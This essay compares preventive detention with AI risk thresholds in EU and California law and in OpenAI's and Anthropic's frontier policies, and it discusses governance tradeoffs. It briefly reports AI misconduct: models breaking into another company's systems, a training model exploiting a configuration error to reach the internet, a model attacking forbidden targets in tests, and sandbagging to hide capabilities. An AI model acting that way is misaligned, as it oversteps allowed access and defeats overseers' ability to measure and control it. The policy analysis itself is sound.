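*Preventive detention* means locking people up for what they might do rather than for what they have done. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court considered a man with a long history of abusing children, who said only his death would guarantee he never did it again. By five votes to four, the Court let Kansas confine him after his prison sentence. It said dangerousness wasn't enough by itself, and the state also had to show a mental abnormality that made him unable to control his behaviour.

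This requirement separates Hendricks from an ordinary robber who will probably rob again. But if he could control himself well enough to deserve prison, it is hard to see why he counts as unable to control himself when his sentence ends. One answer is that control comes in degrees, so a person can have enough to deserve punishment but too little for others to rely on.

Supporters of preventive detention often compare it with quarantine. A traveller with a deadly infection has done nothing wrong, yet most people think the state may isolate her until she recovers. The comparison has limits. A laboratory can usually confirm an infection, and the traveller can't decide not to be infectious, whereas someone who might commit a crime can still decide not to.

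In *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981), Jean Floud and Warren Young defend detention as a fair way to redistribute risk. Releasing the 260 people whom the test flagged places the burden of its uncertainty on their future victims, while detaining them places it on the 180 who are harmless. Floud and Young think everyone starts with a right to be presumed harmless, but that people who have already done serious harm can lose it. This explains why the state may detain a repeat attacker but not a teenager who merely resembles one statistically.

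Anthony Bottoms and Roger Brownsword replied in 1982 that a prisoner who has served his sentence has the same right to freedom as anyone else. They would let the state override that right only when he poses a "vivid danger", which depends on how serious the harm would be, how soon and how often he would be likely to cause it, and how certain the prediction is. This test is stricter than comparing expected harms, and it seems closer to what most people would want if they faced detention themselves. But it has no exact threshold either, and few prisoners would meet it if predictions are as uncertain as the ones Fazel and colleagues studied.

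If the state detains someone only because he is dangerous, it has no reason to make his life unpleasant as well. In 2011, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that preventive detention there was too much like prison. It told lawmakers to make the two clearly different by giving detainees living conditions as close to normal as security allows and therapy that offers a realistic chance of release.

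## Where do AI laws and company policies draw the line?

Lawmakers and companies tend to draw the line at something easier to observe than danger, because the danger of a new AI model is hard to predict from past cases. The model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, whereas psychologists who predict violence can check their tests against what earlier prisoners did after release.

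*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses three kinds of threshold for "frontier" models, the most capable ones. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used to train a model. A *capability threshold* is something the model can do, such as helping a novice make a known poison. A *risk threshold* is a level of risk, such as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

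They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much danger is too much. But they also think risk thresholds are harder to apply. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by more than one percentage point. Its testers find that the model doubles a criminal group's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If 20 groups would try, the chance that at least one succeeds rises by about two points, so the company must hold the model back. If only two groups would try, the chance rises by 0.2 points, and the company may release it. The decision depends on how many groups would try, which the company can't learn by testing the model.

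Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which AI abilities would create that much risk, and then mostly test for those abilities. In 2024, companies seemed to be skipping the first step. A company that skips it can still publish a list of abilities, but nobody else can tell how much risk it means to allow.

Laws also use the amount of harm and the size of the developer:

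| Line drawn on | When people can apply it | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods give the same ability for less computing |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Tests can miss abilities, and an able model may be well behaved |
| Estimated risk | After testing, if at all | Estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more |
| Harm caused | Afterwards | It is too late to prevent the harm |
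| Developer size | At any time | A small company can build a dangerous model |

### Counting calculations

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Act's full definition. A systemic risk comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities", has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights.

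The act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, like the standard for "tall", so it rises as other companies' models improve.

This would be hard for an official to apply, so the act adds a number. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

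6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24

This is just under the threshold. Training on another 2 trillion tokens would put the model over it but probably wouldn't change its behavior much.

A developer whose model crosses the line must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model isn't risky enough to need these rules, and the Commission can also apply them to a model below the line.

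The same amount of computing also produces more ability each year. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest, then an ability that took 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, and a company could reach it without crossing the line.

EU lawmakers knew that a model's risk depends on more than compute. According to a passage of the act quoted by Uuk and colleagues, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on its autonomy, its access to tools and how its developer releases it. Compute measures none of these directly, but a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. That makes it a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

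### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places extra duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Those developers must plan for *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

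The definition has exact numbers for severity but none for likelihood. For large industrial accidents, Britain's HSE gives numbers for both, but an AI developer has to decide what "foreseeable and material" means.

The words "single incident" also exclude harms that add up. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on systemic risks and found 13 categories, including damage to democracy and large-scale discrimination. They say such risks tend to build up gradually, so few of them would fit California's definition.

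The revenue line measures whether a developer can afford the paperwork. That is fair to consider, since a rule that costs $2 million a year barely affects a large company but could put a small one out of business. But by Shavell's argument, a small developer also has less reason to be careful, because it has less to lose in a lawsuit.

Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state partly enforces lines that the companies drew themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the laws of California and the EU, and it applies parts of the company's existing policy. Having companies draw these lines makes use of what they know about their own models, but it also lets them make compliance easier by promising less.

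New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and legislators later amended it to follow California's law more closely. Nothing about AI changes between 50 victims and 100, so legislators clearly chose these thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which addresses the worry that companies would otherwise assess their own compliance.

### High and Critical

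OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses mainly on capability and sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", in three areas. In cybersecurity, both levels involve *exploits*, which use a flaw in software to break in. A *zero-day* exploit uses a flaw the software's makers don't know about yet.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
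| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Does research better than human scientists, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

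A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development as well, because it could do damage inside the company. In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

These thresholds are for "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident could therefore be catastrophic under California's law but fall far short of severe under OpenAI's policy.

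OpenAI also fully tracks a danger only if it can measure the relevant ability and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short but exclude many of the gradual harms that Uuk and colleagues describe. A danger that is hard to measure can still be large. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that need more research, including *sandbagging*, which means doing worse on a test than in real use. A model that could sandbag might score below every capability threshold by hiding what it can do.

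Anthropic's policy draws a similar line in biology and chemistry. Its first threshold, CB-1, covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones that could do much more damage.

### What happened when a model crossed the line

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in 2026, to its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident in July. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

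On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). The evidence of its ability was strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into exploits. It might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. These were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also took over a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

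Even so, OpenAI had to use its judgement, because the definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems and the post describes success against only a few. Treating Astra as Critical seems right, because waiting for more examples would have meant working with a possibly Critical model under weaker safeguards.

OpenAI did not fully halt work on Astra, though someone who read "halt further development" in the framework in 2025 could reasonably have expected it to. It continued some work throughout August under stricter controls, and when it announced that Astra was Critical, it also said the safeguards were good enough for release. The rule's wording allows this because it requires only that OpenAI specify a sufficient standard, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

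The safeguards included limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and monitoring the model for unauthorised actions. OpenAI warned that this monitoring could also interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts would still get past Astra's refusals at least once with a probability of:

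1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Attempts aren't really independent, and other safeguards might catch the ones that succeed, but the calculation shows why a high refusal rate isn't enough by itself.

OpenAI also gave the models very hard security tasks and left tempting targets nearby that they weren't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests of one situation, so they don't show that Astra would behave as well in others.

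Still, they show that the more capable model isn't always the worse behaved. The Hugging Face attack is a clearer example. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical, so the models that broke into another company's systems were all officially below the Critical threshold. Matteucci and colleagues had argued in 2023 that danger depends on a system's tendencies as well as its capability, and a threshold based on capability alone leaves out those tendencies.

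A later pause also followed bad behaviour. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### A change in kind or a convention?

OpenAI presents its two levels as different in kind. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it says that High capabilities could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical ones could create unprecedented new pathways.

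In cybersecurity, the difference between High and Critical models seems to be partly one of quantity. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a High model might already develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. A Critical model does this for many systems and at all severity levels. The world doesn't change in any obvious way when an AI system goes from breaking into five such systems to breaking into ten.

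The requirement that the model work without human help is more than a matter of amount. Suppose a criminal gang has five skilled hackers who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 10,000 hours in total:

| Hacker's time needed per attack | Attacks per year by this gang | Attacks per year by a gang with no hackers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 100 | None |
| 10 hours | 1,000 | None |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | None |
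| None | As many as it can pay to run | As many as it can pay to run |

For the first gang, the danger grows steadily as AI takes over more of the work, while for the second it appears only at the last step, when skill is no longer necessary. That step is a causal threshold, although a real threshold would be less sharp because the second gang could hire someone for an hour.

The distinction between known and new biological weapons may also reflect a real difference in danger. Doctors have vaccines or treatments for some known diseases, and laboratories know what to look for. A new disease could get past all of these defences at once. But novelty comes in degrees, since a slightly altered virus might evade a vaccine and still respond to the usual drugs.

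OpenAI's line for self-improvement doesn't match the causal threshold well. Its second test is whether a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as four weeks instead of 20. A company could reach that speed and stay there, without each improvement leading to a larger one. Research could also start to accelerate by itself when it was only twice as fast as in 2024. The number may still suit OpenAI's stated concern, which is that new abilities would appear faster than people could check them, but the right number for that depends on how many people are checking.

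A few of these lines roughly match a point where the world would behave differently, but most are conventions. That is only a minor criticism, because lawmakers and companies have to draw a line somewhere, and one that people can apply is more useful than a more accurate one that they can't. However, a model isn't safe merely because it falls just below a line.

### Fixed lines and case-by-case judgement

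Traffic law uses both fixed limits and case-by-case judgment. A driver who does 60 in a 50 zone breaks the law even on an empty road. The speed limit is easy to enforce and treats everyone alike. The rule against careless driving covers dangers that the limit misses, which may include doing 50 in thick fog, but a driver can't always be sure in advance how a court will rule.

OpenAI has been moving towards case-by-case judgement. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called for structured safety documents before any frontier model continues reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the kind of evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is harder to argue rigorously about AI models than about those systems. In November 2026, *Managing frontier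 AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company also said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

A review like this can consider what a capability test leaves out, such as whether a model tries to get round restrictions. But OpenAI's own leaders make the decision. An internal group advises them and a board committee oversees them, but they are also competing with other companies, and a vague standard is easier to loosen under pressure than a numerical one.

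A company can also weaken a fixed promise. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it changed its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones decide how fast AI develops, and the world may be no safer. But every company could say this about its rivals, and then none would ever stop, which is a good reason for a line that applies to all of them.

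Courts also make case-by-case judgements. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company's poor security created a public nuisance and broke a law on unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state doesn't need to show that 50 people were hurt. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that its lawyers argue the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. A court could decide this case correctly, but only months after the attack.

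OpenAI has since proposed shared limits for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted to base them on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is:

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

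A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random from eight words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other tests. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

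Perplexity tracks capability more closely than compute does, because it takes better training methods into account. But it depends on how a company sets up the test. If one company's software treats each word as a single token and another's splits every word into two, a model with a perplexity of 8 per token at the first company would have √8, or about 2.8, at the second, even though its predictions are the same. Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The Greek news site adds that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

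Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model would do with its abilities, so it would be risky to treat a score on the safe side of a limit as permission to go ahead. Like compute, it would work better as a reason to look closely at a model. A line that only triggers an inspection can be crude and cautious, since a false alarm means only some extra time and paperwork for the company. Stopping a model's development is a much heavier burden, so that decision should depend on what the inspectors find, including how the model behaves and how good its safeguards are. The inspectors would also need to come from outside the company, or a developer whose model crossed the line would need only its own permission to continue.
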